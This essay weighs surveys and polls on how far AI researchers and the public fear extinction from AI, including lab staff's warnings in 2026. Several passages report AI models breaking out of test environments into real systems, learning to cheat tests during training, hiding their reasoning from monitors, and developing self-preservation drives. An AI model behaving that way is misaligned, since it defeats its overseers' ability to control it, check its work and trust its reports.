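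Extinction also wasn't one of the 24 options, because the list mostly describes causes and extinction is an outcome. Specialists who feared it could have chosen weapons, dangerous capabilities, misaligned AI or reckless competition between developers, so their answers would have been split among several options. The same probably happened at UCL, where answers were spread across 51 categories, leaving each with a small share.

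### Do researchers see AI as a normal technology?

O'Donovan and colleagues explain the 3% differently. They conclude that researchers tend to see AI as "normal technology" (a phrase from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor) rather than a potential superintelligence. On this reading, researchers worry that someone may use AI badly or that it may fail, much as people worry about cars or medicines.

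Much of the survey fits the view that researchers see nothing out of the ordinary in AI. Nearly a quarter of the answers to the open question concerned the way people use AI, and 87% of respondents thought its benefits were at least as great as its risks. But 51% agreed that AGI is inevitable, and only 24% disagreed. The survey didn't define AGI, so some of the 51% may have had a fairly modest system in mind. Even so, most definitions of AGI describe machines on a par with humans, so it is hard to say that a group sees AI as ordinary when half of it expects AGI.

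Expecting AGI isn't enough to make a researcher put extinction first. Among researchers who thought AGI inevitable, 5% wrote about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who didn't think so. Only 2% of the first group wrote about hype, compared with 10% of the second. Anyone who thinks AGI will never arrive has little reason to fear what it might do. But about 95% of those who thought it inevitable also named some other worry, and as a group they were more eager than their colleagues to develop AI quickly.

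Whether AI researchers worry about extinction may depend on what kind of thing they believe an advanced AI would be. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at a large machine learning conference, and asked the 111 who took part how far they agreed with nine statements. The answers formed two clusters. In the first, which Field calls "AI as a controllable tool", respondents tended to agree that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own, that people can always turn them off and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. In the second, "AI as an uncontrollable agent", they tended to agree that advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control, and that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

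If AI is a tool, the danger comes from the people who use it, so researchers would naturally worry about misuse or misinformation. That would explain why these concerns top the UCL list. But researchers don't divide neatly into two camps. At least a fifth of the sample agreed both that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and that people overstate those risks. Overall, 51% expected advanced AIs to develop drives for self-preservation, 37% thought future AIs would be mere tools, and 35% believed that people could always switch off an AI that behaved badly.

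Some people also expect a catastrophe without rogue AI. When Field asked for the top misconception about catastrophic risk from AI, one respondent complained that people attribute it to rogue AI and overlook "slow structural harms to society that accumulate", such as fake news and inequality. That respondent would probably have been counted under misinformation or inequality in the UCL survey, despite taking catastrophe seriously.

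### Does unfamiliarity explain the lack of concern?

Field suspects that many researchers are unconcerned because they don't know the arguments. Only 21% of the sample knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well. This prediction, that AIs with different goals will seek similar means, is one of the basic ideas in AI safety. The paper's summary overstates the unfamiliarity by saying that only 21% had "heard of" the term. In the detailed results, 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name, so the other 37% knew at least a little about it.

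People who knew AI safety terms were generally more worried. Of those familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% thought we can always just turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of everyone else. People more familiar with instrumental convergence also tended to agree less that catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23). Differences in familiarity with the term would account for only about 5% of the variation in opinion.

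The few AI safety researchers in the sample knew the terms and were far more worried than the rest, so they alone could have produced much of that correlation. Researchers can also accept an idea without knowing the term for it. Most of the sample had little or no knowledge of instrumental convergence, yet half thought that advanced AIs would develop a drive to preserve themselves. Unfamiliarity with technical terms also extended beyond safety, as 43% of the sample said they didn't know empirical risk minimisation, a standard concept in machine learning theory.

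People may also read about AI safety because they are already concerned. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from an AI safety fellowship, which few people would join if they thought the danger imaginary. The Harvard audience in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* also gave high estimates before the event began. Field's explanation could still be right, because earlier reading may have worried these people in the first place. Friends or colleagues who talk about AI risk could also lead someone both to learn the vocabulary and to worry.

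Field's survey included a small experiment that might have separated these explanations. Each participant read one of four short texts, assigned at random. Three warned about the dangers of technology, including an excerpt by Stuart Russell on AI that pursues the wrong goals. The fourth, included for comparison, was a magazine article about AI that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk. Participants rated the nine statements before and after reading. Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance.

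This is weak evidence against the idea that researchers would worry if someone showed them the arguments. The reading took less than five minutes, which is too short to become familiar with a field. Only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 per text, so the experiment could detect only a large effect.

ESPAI provides a better reason to doubt that researchers' estimates are low because they are unfamiliar with the arguments. Respondents who had barely thought about smarter-than-human machines had the same median estimate as the full sample. If unfamiliarity were the main reason for low concern, their estimates should have been closer to zero.

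Unfamiliarity may have more influence on which worries come to mind. A researcher who has never read about loss of control might well answer "5%" when a survey asks about it, but would be unlikely to bring it up unprompted. That would explain why the median estimate is 5% in one survey, while only 3% of researchers in another name extinction as their main worry. Neither the UCL survey nor Field's can confirm this, because O'Donovan and colleagues don't report how much the UCL respondents knew about AI safety, and Field didn't ask respondents for their main worry.

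## Have AI researchers become more worried since 2024?

Researchers gave slightly higher estimates of the danger in 2024 than in 2023, but nobody has repeated the questions in a large survey since. AI Impacts published the 2024 wave of ESPAI only in September 2026, 21 months after respondents answered. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the median answer to the plain question about extinction or disempowerment rose from 5% to 10%. The doubled median overstates the change, because the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%, and the share of respondents who gave at least 10% on the three extinction questions together rose only from about 47% to 51%. The rise may also partly reflect who answered, because the response rate fell from 15% to 10%.

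In the summer of 2026, after those researchers had answered, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems, as Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) recounts. On 8 September, OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. The evidence on how researchers reacted is mainly public statements, leaks to journalists and one small survey.

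### The warnings of September 2026

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in his 6 September essay "An Alien Mind" that the company's internal results had made him more confident that progress could continue into recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help develop more capable successors. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes his view that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" to anyone who has grasped the stakes.

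Two days later Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. In the most quoted line, which appears in Free Press Journal's *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'*, he wrote that AI's developers sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". That line describes what his colleagues think is possible, without giving a probability. He didn't mean all of them, since he complained in the same thread that many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes".

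Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. Outlook India's *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’?* quotes him as saying of the chance that AI kills all humans, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade". He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, but he called the risk from existing models "low". Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* notes that the estimate is Hubinger's own, not the company's.

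On 9 September Paul Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. Christiano co-invented a training method behind ChatGPT and later led safety work at the US government's AI centre. Raj reports in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks* that Christiano wrote of a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". If companies build superintelligence "without more robust alignment", he expects humans to lose control of it permanently, and in that case "most people could die". He did not predict that companies would do this or that everyone would die.

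Other researchers also put numbers on the danger. Their estimates look comparable at first, but they cover different outcomes and periods.

| Researcher | Probability | Outcome | Time span or condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | More than 10% | AI kills all humans | Within a decade |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10% is "not an unreasonable estimate" | AI kills all humans | Within a decade |
| Neel Nanda | At least 10% | Human extinction | Not reported |
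| Geoffrey Irving | About 50% | Superintelligence kills everyone | Mostly because of what people do in the next few to ten years |
| Alex Turner | About one in three | Extinction or a catastrophic derailment of civilisation | Ten years in one news report, none in another |
| Paul Christiano (November) | About 50% | AI takeover | If people build AI as fast and as easily as they can |

Several of these people stressed how rough their numbers were. Hinton told the BBC that "Nobody knows how to estimate it", as IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) reports. Irving, a former chief scientist of Britain's AI Security Institute, said he had settled on a range of 10% to 90% some years ago, could not narrow it, and decided that the honest course was to give the middle, according to Glavred's *Угроза полного уничтожения человечества*. His 50% was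 therefore not a response to anything that happened in 2026. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) notes that inside an AI company, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. Even so, Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, called his own estimate "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

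The headlines left out some of the qualifications. Turner, who used to work at Google DeepMind, gave his estimate at a conference in India. NDTV Profit's *Sounding the Alarm* (2026) reports that the estimate covered a derailed civilisation as well as extinction, and that he called it an intuitive judgement, not the output of a model. NDTV's headline, *1 In 3 Chance AI Will Kill Humanity In 10 Years*, mentions only extinction.

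### Changed minds or louder voices?

A wave of warnings can mean that researchers have become more worried, or that people who were already worried have started to say so. Coxon's account supports the second explanation. He wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear in private.

The public warnings could also have come with little or no change in opinion. In the 2024 wave of ESPAI, about 760 people gave extinction or disempowerment at least a 10% chance. If one in fifty of them had decided to speak up after Coxon's posts, there would have been about fifteen warnings, more than the nine that Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) had collected from experts by 10 September 2026. Still, Hubinger's estimate is more alarming than a typical 10% in ESPAI, because it leaves out disempowerment and covers only the next decade.

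Christiano did change his mind, at least about timing. In the notes to a 2023 interview, *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, Patel described Christiano's timelines for very advanced AI as relatively modest, with a 15% chance by 2030 and 40% by 2040. In November 2026 Christiano said there was a reasonable chance that companies would produce AI much better than humans at almost everything within a year. He called what had been a hypothetical risk "a pretty severe risk even over the next 6-12 months" (quoted in thezvi, 2026, *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*). In the same commentary, thezvi also notes that, apart from the timing, Christiano might have described much the same dangers in 2016.

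Christiano estimates a 50% chance of takeover (lectures in Christiano 2026, in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). He hopes people will be more careful than the estimate assumes, but thinks the risk would remain exceptionally high even with realistic policy responses.

Hinton has also shortened his timeline. He used to expect AI to surpass human intelligence in about a decade and now thinks it might take only eighteen months, according to HeadTopics' *Geoffrey Hinton Warns of AI Extinction Risk Within Three Years*. But he reached this view after attending Christiano's lectures, so the two changes are not independent evidence. Hinton's 10% estimate is no higher than his earlier 10% to 20%.

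ESPAI shows a similar pattern on a larger scale. Respondents to the 2023 wave gave high-level machine intelligence an even chance of arriving by 2047. In the 2024 wave, that date was 2042, but estimates of the danger were only slightly higher. Researchers may feel more urgency without thinking catastrophe is much more likely overall.

### Doubts inside the leading companies

On 24 November Axios reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI doubted whether their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. The report drew on more than two dozen sources, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*. The employees' two main concerns were that rewarding models for passing tests in training can teach them to cheat, and that models increasingly conceal their reasoning from the people who monitor them. Some insiders thought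 the companies could fix these problems, while others wanted training to stop.

IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too* adds that staff found models difficult, and sometimes impossible, to control in some tests. One researcher told Axios that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully". OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said that it might hold models back even if doing so hurt the company. Neither company disputed, in the replies reported, that employees had such doubts.

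These doubts are about existing systems, whereas the September warnings were mostly about future ones. But an employee who opposes releasing a model because it would help criminals hack banks may not believe that it could end humanity. We also can't tell from two dozen sources what share of the staff agrees, because journalists look for people who have something to report.

The report is still valuable because many of the people it describes are probably missing from ESPAI. AI Impacts thinks that researchers at the leading companies are under-represented in its 2024 sample, since these companies now publish less at the conferences from which it draws names. The survey results might therefore barely change even if these researchers became much more worried. Their opinions are especially informative because they see new models before anyone else. However, Anthropic has always presented itself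 as the more safety-minded company, so it has probably attracted people who were already worried.

### Researchers who are not persuaded

Many prominent scientists have heard the warnings and still disagree. The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman wrote one of the more detailed replies, *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), after OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated mathematical manuscripts on 6 October. He accepts that many of the results are correct but denies that they show AI can invent new concepts or keep improving itself without human direction. He calls predictions that AGI will soon kill everyone "irresponsible".

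He mainly criticises the idea of recursive self-improvement. Existing systems can rewrite parts of their own software or speed up the training of their successors, but in his view they "do not come close to demonstrating a self-sustaining acceleration of general intelligence". He compares this with attempts to create life in the laboratory, where chemists can make many of a cell's components but, after seventy years of work, still can't get them to sustain one another. He also argues that developers train AI towards goals that people have set, such as predicting the next word, whereas the great advances in science replaced the existing framework. He questions whether gradient-based training could get from Newtonian mechanics to general relativity.

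Klainerman's argument is a good reason to doubt that an intelligence explosion is certain, but a weaker reason to dismiss the danger, because an AI system might not need to invent a new physics to escape human control. Pachocki similarly says that a system could become dangerous by surpassing people in enough areas, even if not in all of them. The failure so far to create life also doesn't show that self-improving AI is impossible, since engineers can already change and test software far more easily than chemists can assemble a cell.

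Other sceptics give different reasons. According to Antena 3's *Avertismentul unui membru din conducerea OpenAI*, the AI researcher Gary Marcus accepts that AI could worsen cyberattacks, biological weapons and disinformation but sees no credible scenario for extinction in the near term. Axios reports that Yann LeCun, who founded AMI Labs, considers an AI catastrophe "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". Marcus and LeCun, like Coxon and Hubinger, are not a representative sample of AI researchers.

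### What the newer surveys add

The most direct evidence about ordinary researchers since the summer of 2026 comes from Cybernews, an online publication about cybersecurity. Between 1 and 9 October, it surveyed 103 people who had published or contributed to AI papers. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* gives the fullest account of the results. Asked whether AI capable of improving itself could pose a major risk to humanity within five years, 30.4% found this very plausible, 33.3% somewhat plausible and 7.8% not at all plausible. About 55% wanted development of the most advanced systems to slow down (39.2%) or stop temporarily (15.7%), while 25.5% would keep the current pace. Yet 48.5% expected AI to have a good effect on humanity in the long run, and 29.1% expected a bad one.

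A respondent who gives a major disaster a 3% chance might well call it somewhat plausible, and a major risk to humanity need not mean extinction. In the same survey, more than four in ten respondents gave at least a 10% chance to a catastrophe caused by AI this century, according to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*. In 2023, 41% of those who answered ESPAI's 100-year question gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or disempowerment. A "catastrophe" could include much milder outcomes than these, so one would expect a much higher share in 2026 if researchers had become far more worried.

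The answers about pace look more like a shift, because only about 35% of ESPAI respondents in 2023 preferred slower progress. But Grace's team asked which pace of AI progress in general would make people most optimistic, while Cybernews asked about the most advanced systems. A researcher might want OpenAI to slow down without wanting slower progress in medical imaging. The ESPAI answers show that unease about the pace already extended beyond safety campaigners in 2023, although Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, takes the Cybernews results to suggest that it is "no longer confined to a small group of safety campaigners".

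Asked to choose the greatest risk of the next ten years, 37.9% of respondents chose misuse by people, 28.2% chose structural effects such as concentrated power, and 20.4% chose misaligned AI. The share for misalignment is higher than for any similar worry in the UCL survey, but UCL respondents had to think of a worry themselves.

The survey's weaknesses make even these comparisons uncertain. If the 103 people were a random sample, the 55% who wanted to slow or halt development would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so the true share could be below half. But they may not resemble a random sample, and Playtech doesn't explain how Cybernews recruited them or how many people declined. As a news publication, Cybernews also benefits from striking results. It ran the survey weeks after Coxon's posts, when extinction was in the headlines, so some of the worry could fade with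 the coverage.

The February 2026 survey of AI safety leaders found a median estimate of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100, but it is even less useful for detecting a shift. Half of the 59 respondents answered between 14% and 50%, nobody answered less than 5%, and the organisers acknowledge that the sample leans towards people who are worried. The survey also predates the summer's break-ins. On average, respondents leaned slightly against devoting more resources to preventing takeovers by misaligned AI, while 73% wanted more for preventing people from using AI to seize power, so not all of them were thinking mainly of rogue AI.

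It is too early to say that AI researchers as a whole have become much more worried since 2024. A substantial rise could have gone unnoticed, especially inside the leading companies. The clearest changes are that senior people at those companies now publicly warn of extinction under their own names, and that a few of the best-known researchers expect the danger much sooner than they once did.

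## How many members of the public think AI could end humanity, and how much does it weigh with them?

Most Americans say there is at least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity, but very few rank AI among the issues that matter most to them. The share who express the fear depends heavily on how the question is worded, and has ranged from 9% to 73% in polls since 2023.

### What the pollsters asked

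In the widest-ranging recent poll, the research firm Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults online for the news organisation Politico between 13 and 15 September 2026, days after Coxon resigned from Anthropic. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate risk, so 63% saw at least a moderate risk.

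Public First also questioned more than 2,000 people in each of Britain, Canada, France, Germany and Spain. Across these five countries and the United States, between 55% and 65% saw at least a moderate risk, while 22% to 33% saw a very low risk or none, according to the Ukrainian-language site Irtafax. The Romanian broadcaster Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global* puts the share who saw at least a moderate risk at nearly two-thirds in the United States, France, Britain and Canada. In the United States, 17% thought humanity's destruction almost certain, compared with an average of 12% across all six countries, which implies an average of about 11% in the other five.

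Later that month, Quinnipiac University asked American adults how concerned they were that future AI systems could threaten human survival. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 38% were very concerned, 35% were somewhat concerned, and 25% were not so concerned or not concerned at all. In an October 2025 poll by Yahoo and YouGov, 53% of Americans called it somewhat or very likely that "AI will destroy humanity", according to Android Central.

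The American magazine The Argument polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026 and found a lower figure. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* reports that 27% thought humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI.

The best baseline is a survey of 2,444 American adults that the research organisation Rethink Priorities conducted in April 2023, about a month before the Center for AI Safety published its extinction statement. Rethink Priorities based its questions on a YouGov poll from that spring, but changed some it considered ambiguous. YouGov had asked how likely AI was to cause extinction without giving a time frame, so respondents could have been thinking of the very distant future. Rethink Priorities asked about the next 10 years and the next 50.

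| Poll | Date | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities | April 2023 | Likelihood that AI causes extinction within 10 years | 9% at least moderately likely |
| Rethink Priorities | April 2023 | The same, within 50 years | 22% at least moderately likely |
| YouGov | Spring 2023 | Likelihood that AI causes extinction, no time limit | 44% somewhat or very likely |
| Yahoo/YouGov | October 2025 | Likelihood that "AI will destroy humanity" | 53% somewhat or very likely |
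| The Argument | May–June 2026 | Whether AI is likely to cause human extinction | 27% likely |
| Politico/Public First | September 2026 | Size of the risk that AI destroys humanity | 63% at least moderate |
| Quinnipiac | September 2026 | Concern that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% very or somewhat concerned |

The first three results range from 9% to 44%, even though they come from the same few weeks and opinion can't have changed much in that time. The time limit probably explains much of the difference. The answer options may also have contributed, because "somewhat likely" sounds weaker than "moderately likely".

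Quinnipiac got the highest figure, 73%, with the question that requires the least belief in the risk. Someone who gives extinction a 1% chance could well be somewhat concerned that AI "could potentially" threaten survival. Rethink Priorities notes that people may read a question about concern in at least three ways: how probable the outcome is, how bad it would be, or how anxious they feel about it.

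The Politico question is more directly about risk, but "moderate" has no fixed meaning. A researcher who gives extinction a 5% chance, the median in most waves of ESPAI, might call that a moderate risk or a very low one, so we can't tell from the poll whether the public is more worried than researchers are. "Moderate" also seems to have been the middle option, which people without a firm opinion often choose. If we count only the answers above "moderate", 37% of Americans saw a significant risk or near-certainty.

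It is harder to explain why 53% of Americans thought AI was likely to "destroy humanity" when, eight months later, only 27% of registered voters thought it was likely to cause extinction. Some people may have taken "destroy humanity" to include ruining human relationships or culture without anyone dying. Registered voters may also differ from other adults. Overall, between about a quarter and a half of Americans seem to consider extinction or something like it likely, and about six in ten see at least a moderate risk.

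### Has the fear grown since 2023?

YouGov's two polls are the easiest to compare. The share who thought catastrophe likely rose from 44% in 2023 to 53% in 2025, although some of the rise may come from a change in the question's wording, from "extinction" to "destroy humanity". Concern seems to have risen by more. In 2023, 46% told YouGov they were very or somewhat concerned that AI might end the human race, and in 2026, 73% gave Quinnipiac a similar answer, but the pollsters and the wording differ.

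General attitudes to AI have also become more negative. In Rethink Priorities' 2023 survey, 48% expected AI to do more good than harm and 31% expected the reverse. By September 2026, 53% of Quinnipiac's respondents expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives and 34% expected the reverse. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that 52% of Americans are more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021. Among people aged 30 and over, most of that rise came in the first two years, too early for the warnings of 2026 to have caused it.

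The September polls may have caught a temporary peak in fear of extinction, because extinction was in the headlines. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 American adults that ended on 20 September, 69% had followed the news of AI companies calling for a slowdown, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. Yet the headlines hardly changed people's general opinion of AI. The share who told Reuters/Ipsos that AI was having a negative effect on society was 36% in August and 39% in September, a difference that chance could explain. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share who expected more harm than good was 55% in March and 53% in September. Neither question mentioned extinction, so fear of extinction could still have risen sharply.

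*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports that public concern about loss of control is "holding steady" at around 60%. Its evidence includes a survey of more than 10,000 people in the United States and Europe by the Seismic Foundation, a nonprofit that wants the public to press for responsible AI and where Trippenbach and Scala work. This contradicts a claim about an earlier period, that the foundation found this concern had fallen from 67% to 36% in two years. The foundation's own report on the survey, *On the Razor's Edge* (2025), conflicts with the claim less directly, as its overall message is that people increasingly expect AI to make their lives worse.

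Other American polls from 2025 also fit steady concern better than a fall. Futurism reports that 67% of the more than 4,400 adults in a Reuters/Ipsos poll expected AI to have consequences beyond our control. In the Yahoo/YouGov poll, 63% thought it likely that AI would become too intelligent for humans to control. Concern therefore probably didn't fall, at least among Americans. The claim that it did may come from comparing two different questions, or from one of the polls that Trippenbach and colleagues cite as suggesting a decline in concern about harms from AI.

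Even if the 36% figure was accurate in 2025, it could be consistent with Quinnipiac's 73% in September 2026. Seismic surveyed people in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland in June 2025, a year before AI agents broke out of their test environments. The questions also cover different fears. Someone who expects people to keep control of AI can still worry that terrorists will use it to threaten human survival.

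### Do Republicans and Democrats differ?

American voters are less divided over fear of extinction from AI than over many political issues. In the Politico poll, 17% of those who voted for the right in 2024 thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, as did 17% of those who voted for the left. Including those who saw a significant or moderate risk, the totals were 61% on the right and 72% on the left. Most of the gap comes from the "significant risk" option, which 17% of the right and 26% of the left chose.

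A YouGov survey of 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September 2026, reported in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, also found that views of AI don't closely follow party or age. People who expected AI to take jobs were more pessimistic about its other effects too. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), which covers an October poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, reports that concern about jobs is bipartisan.

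AI's environmental effects divide the parties more. Common Dreams quotes an Associated Press poll from September in which about two-thirds of Democrats, half of independents and four in ten Republicans were extremely or very concerned about them. Partisan differences over the environment may also affect how people rank the risk of extinction from AI. When Rethink Priorities asked in 2023 for the most likely cause of human extinction, about 6% of Republicans and 3% of Democrats chose AI. Democrats were much more likely to choose climate change, which left fewer of them to choose anything else.

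### Why agreement questions inflate concern

Polls that ask people whether they agree that AI is dangerous, or how concerned they are, tend to exaggerate how much the danger matters to them. One reason is that many people readily agree with whatever a pollster suggests, especially on subjects they have rarely thought about. This may have happened in the Yahoo/YouGov poll, where 53% thought it likely that AI would destroy humanity and 60% thought it likely that AI would help solve problems such as cancer and climate change. At least 13% must have said both. Both can be true, since a very powerful technology could do great good before it did great harm, but people who say yes to most things would also give those answers.

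People can also agree with a poll statement without giving anything up. In Quinnipiac University's September poll, 91% thought it important for the United States to establish guardrails for AI, and about eight in ten respondents to the Associated Press poll in October wanted AI kept under human control. Few people would probably oppose either in principle. Respondents didn't have to say what they would give up for these goals, or whether they mattered more than cheaper housing.

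Small changes in wording can greatly affect such loosely held opinions. In early 2023, Monmouth University found that only 9% of Americans expected AI to do more good than harm. About two months later, Rethink Priorities found that 48% did. Monmouth had described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", which may have made people think of hostile robots, and had offered fewer answer options.

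People might also understate their fear to avoid sounding foolish. Rethink Priorities tested this by asking respondents what percentage of other Americans thought extinction within ten years was at least moderately likely, since people who hide an opinion may still attribute it to others. The average guess was 18% and the median was 13%, while 9% of respondents said they thought so themselves. The gap may mean that some respondents hid their fear, or that they misjudged what others think.

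### What people worry about when they have to choose

The clearest evidence that extinction risk weighs little with the public comes from The Argument's poll, which asked the same voters about extinction and their political priorities. In that poll, 27% of voters thought extinction likely, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. About 2% of voters did both, while 25% thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two.

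Those 2% are about 7% of the voters who expected extinction. Among all other voters, about 5% put AI in their top two. Both figures are approximate because of rounding. Believing that AI will probably end humanity seems to make a voter hardly any more likely to treat it as a political priority. Voters who say they expect extinction but don't treat AI as a priority probably don't believe it very firmly, or think that nobody could stop it.

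The title of Jain's article overstates the result by saying that these voters "don't care". Voters could name only two issues, and someone who can't pay the rent may put the cost of living first and still be frightened of AI. The poll also predates OpenAI's and Anthropic's disclosures that their models had broken into real computer systems, so AI may have become a higher priority since.

Still, other polls have found similar results. When Rethink Priorities asked people in 2023 to choose the most likely cause of human extinction, 42% chose nuclear war and only 4% chose AI, which came last of the five specific threats. Many of the other 96% could have put AI second. But 72% also said that in their daily lives they worried little or not at all about AI's negative effects. Across all respondents, worry was more closely linked to expecting AI to do more harm than good than to expecting extinction.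 Trippenbach and colleagues report that in Seismic's five-country survey, people ranked the use of AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment.

When Quinnipiac asked respondents in September to choose between two dangers from AI, 52% were more concerned about people using it to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing so. The CBS survey found that most Americans worry about AI acting on its own to harm people, but that even more worry about people using it to harm others. These answers show that rogue AI isn't the public's main fear, but they are poor evidence of how many people fear extinction, because a person could use AI to design a pathogen that kills everyone. It is also striking that a third of respondents chose autonomous agents over a more familiar danger.

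When asked open-ended questions, people raise more ordinary problems. Civiqs' *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025) draws on polling of more than 10,000 Americans between April and August 2025. Two-thirds did not trust AI to be safe, and the main reasons they gave were inaccurate information, malicious use, and too little control and regulation. The last could include fear of losing control of AI, but could just as easily refer to privacy law. In a Pew survey from June 2025, 57% rated the risks of AI to society as high. When asked why, they most often mentioned weakened human skills and connections, according to a summary by the website jc-aiwiki.

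More people worry about jobs than about extinction. In Pew Research Center's survey of 3,488 adults in June 2026, 71% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in the United States over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. Among adults under 30, the share rose from 61% to 73%. Pew also asked whether people feel more concerned or excited about AI "in daily life". That wording draws attention to work and relationships, so the 52% who were more concerned doesn't measure fear of extinction. The questions about jobs and the environment each cover one harm, so they don't show how people rank these fears against extinction. The agreement questions about survival have the same weakness.

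### Why some people rejected the extinction statement

In 2023, 59% of Americans surveyed by Rethink Priorities agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and 26% disagreed. The organisation then asked a new sample to explain their answers, to find out why people disagreed. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports that 31.2% of this sample disagreed, and sorts their reasons into themes.

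| Reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36.0% |
| AI won't cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| People will control AI | 8.8% |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% |
| AI isn't capable of such harm | 5.0% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% |

The most common objection was to ranking AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, not to the existence of a risk. Many respondents thought it absurd to compare AI with nuclear war, and others said climate change was more urgent. Younger people were more likely than older people to say that other priorities mattered more (43.3% against 27.8%). Some of the people who objected to the ranking might have agreed with a statement that didn't mention pandemics or nuclear war.

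Only 23.4% of those who disagreed, or about 7% of the whole sample, said outright that AI wouldn't cause extinction. More people may have thought so without writing it down. Some who said it still feared other harms, such as governments using AI against their own citizens.

Respondents who said AI was "not yet" a threat are the most likely to have changed their answers since 2023. One complained that Apple's assistant Siri couldn't even take down a text message reliably. Another recalled writing a research paper in 1984 about how AI would destroy humanity, and pointed out that 39 years later we were still here. AI agents now complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so Siri is no longer a good example of AI's limits. The second argument is still not very convincing, since nobody in 1984 had built anything like the systems that worry people now.

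Rethink Priorities points out that many of these respondents seemed to treat "not yet" as a complete answer, without explaining why it would be safe to wait. They may have assumed that progress would be slow or that governments would react in time. The same assumptions could explain why a voter who expects eventual extinction doesn't make it a priority at the next election.

### What would show that the belief carries weight?

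Better evidence would be whether people make sacrifices because of this belief. Searching the internet takes very little effort, but even searches suggest low interest, at least until 2025. Trippenbach and colleagues found that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low despite the 2023 extinction statement and the open letter calling for a pause. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until August 2025, when the press reported on young people who had killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots. Worried people may have searched for other terms.

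Concern hasn't stopped people from using AI either. Newsmax's *Quinnipiac Poll* (2026) reports a March survey of 1,397 adults in which 80% were at least somewhat concerned about AI. Yet 51% used it to research topics, up from 37% a year earlier, and the share who had never used AI fell to 27%. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* also found that the share of adults who had used a major AI tool rose from 50% in November 2024 to 72% in its latest survey. This is weak evidence that people don't mean what they say about extinction, because one person giving up a chatbot doesn't make humanity any safer. Someone who fears climate change may still drive to work for the same reason.

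Donations would be more informative. A pollster could give each respondent $10 and let them keep it or divide it among charities, including one that works to prevent catastrophe from AI. If people who call extinction likely gave that charity no more than other people did, their belief would seem to carry little weight. If they gave much more, the low ranking of AI in political polls might only mean that they don't expect politicians to help.

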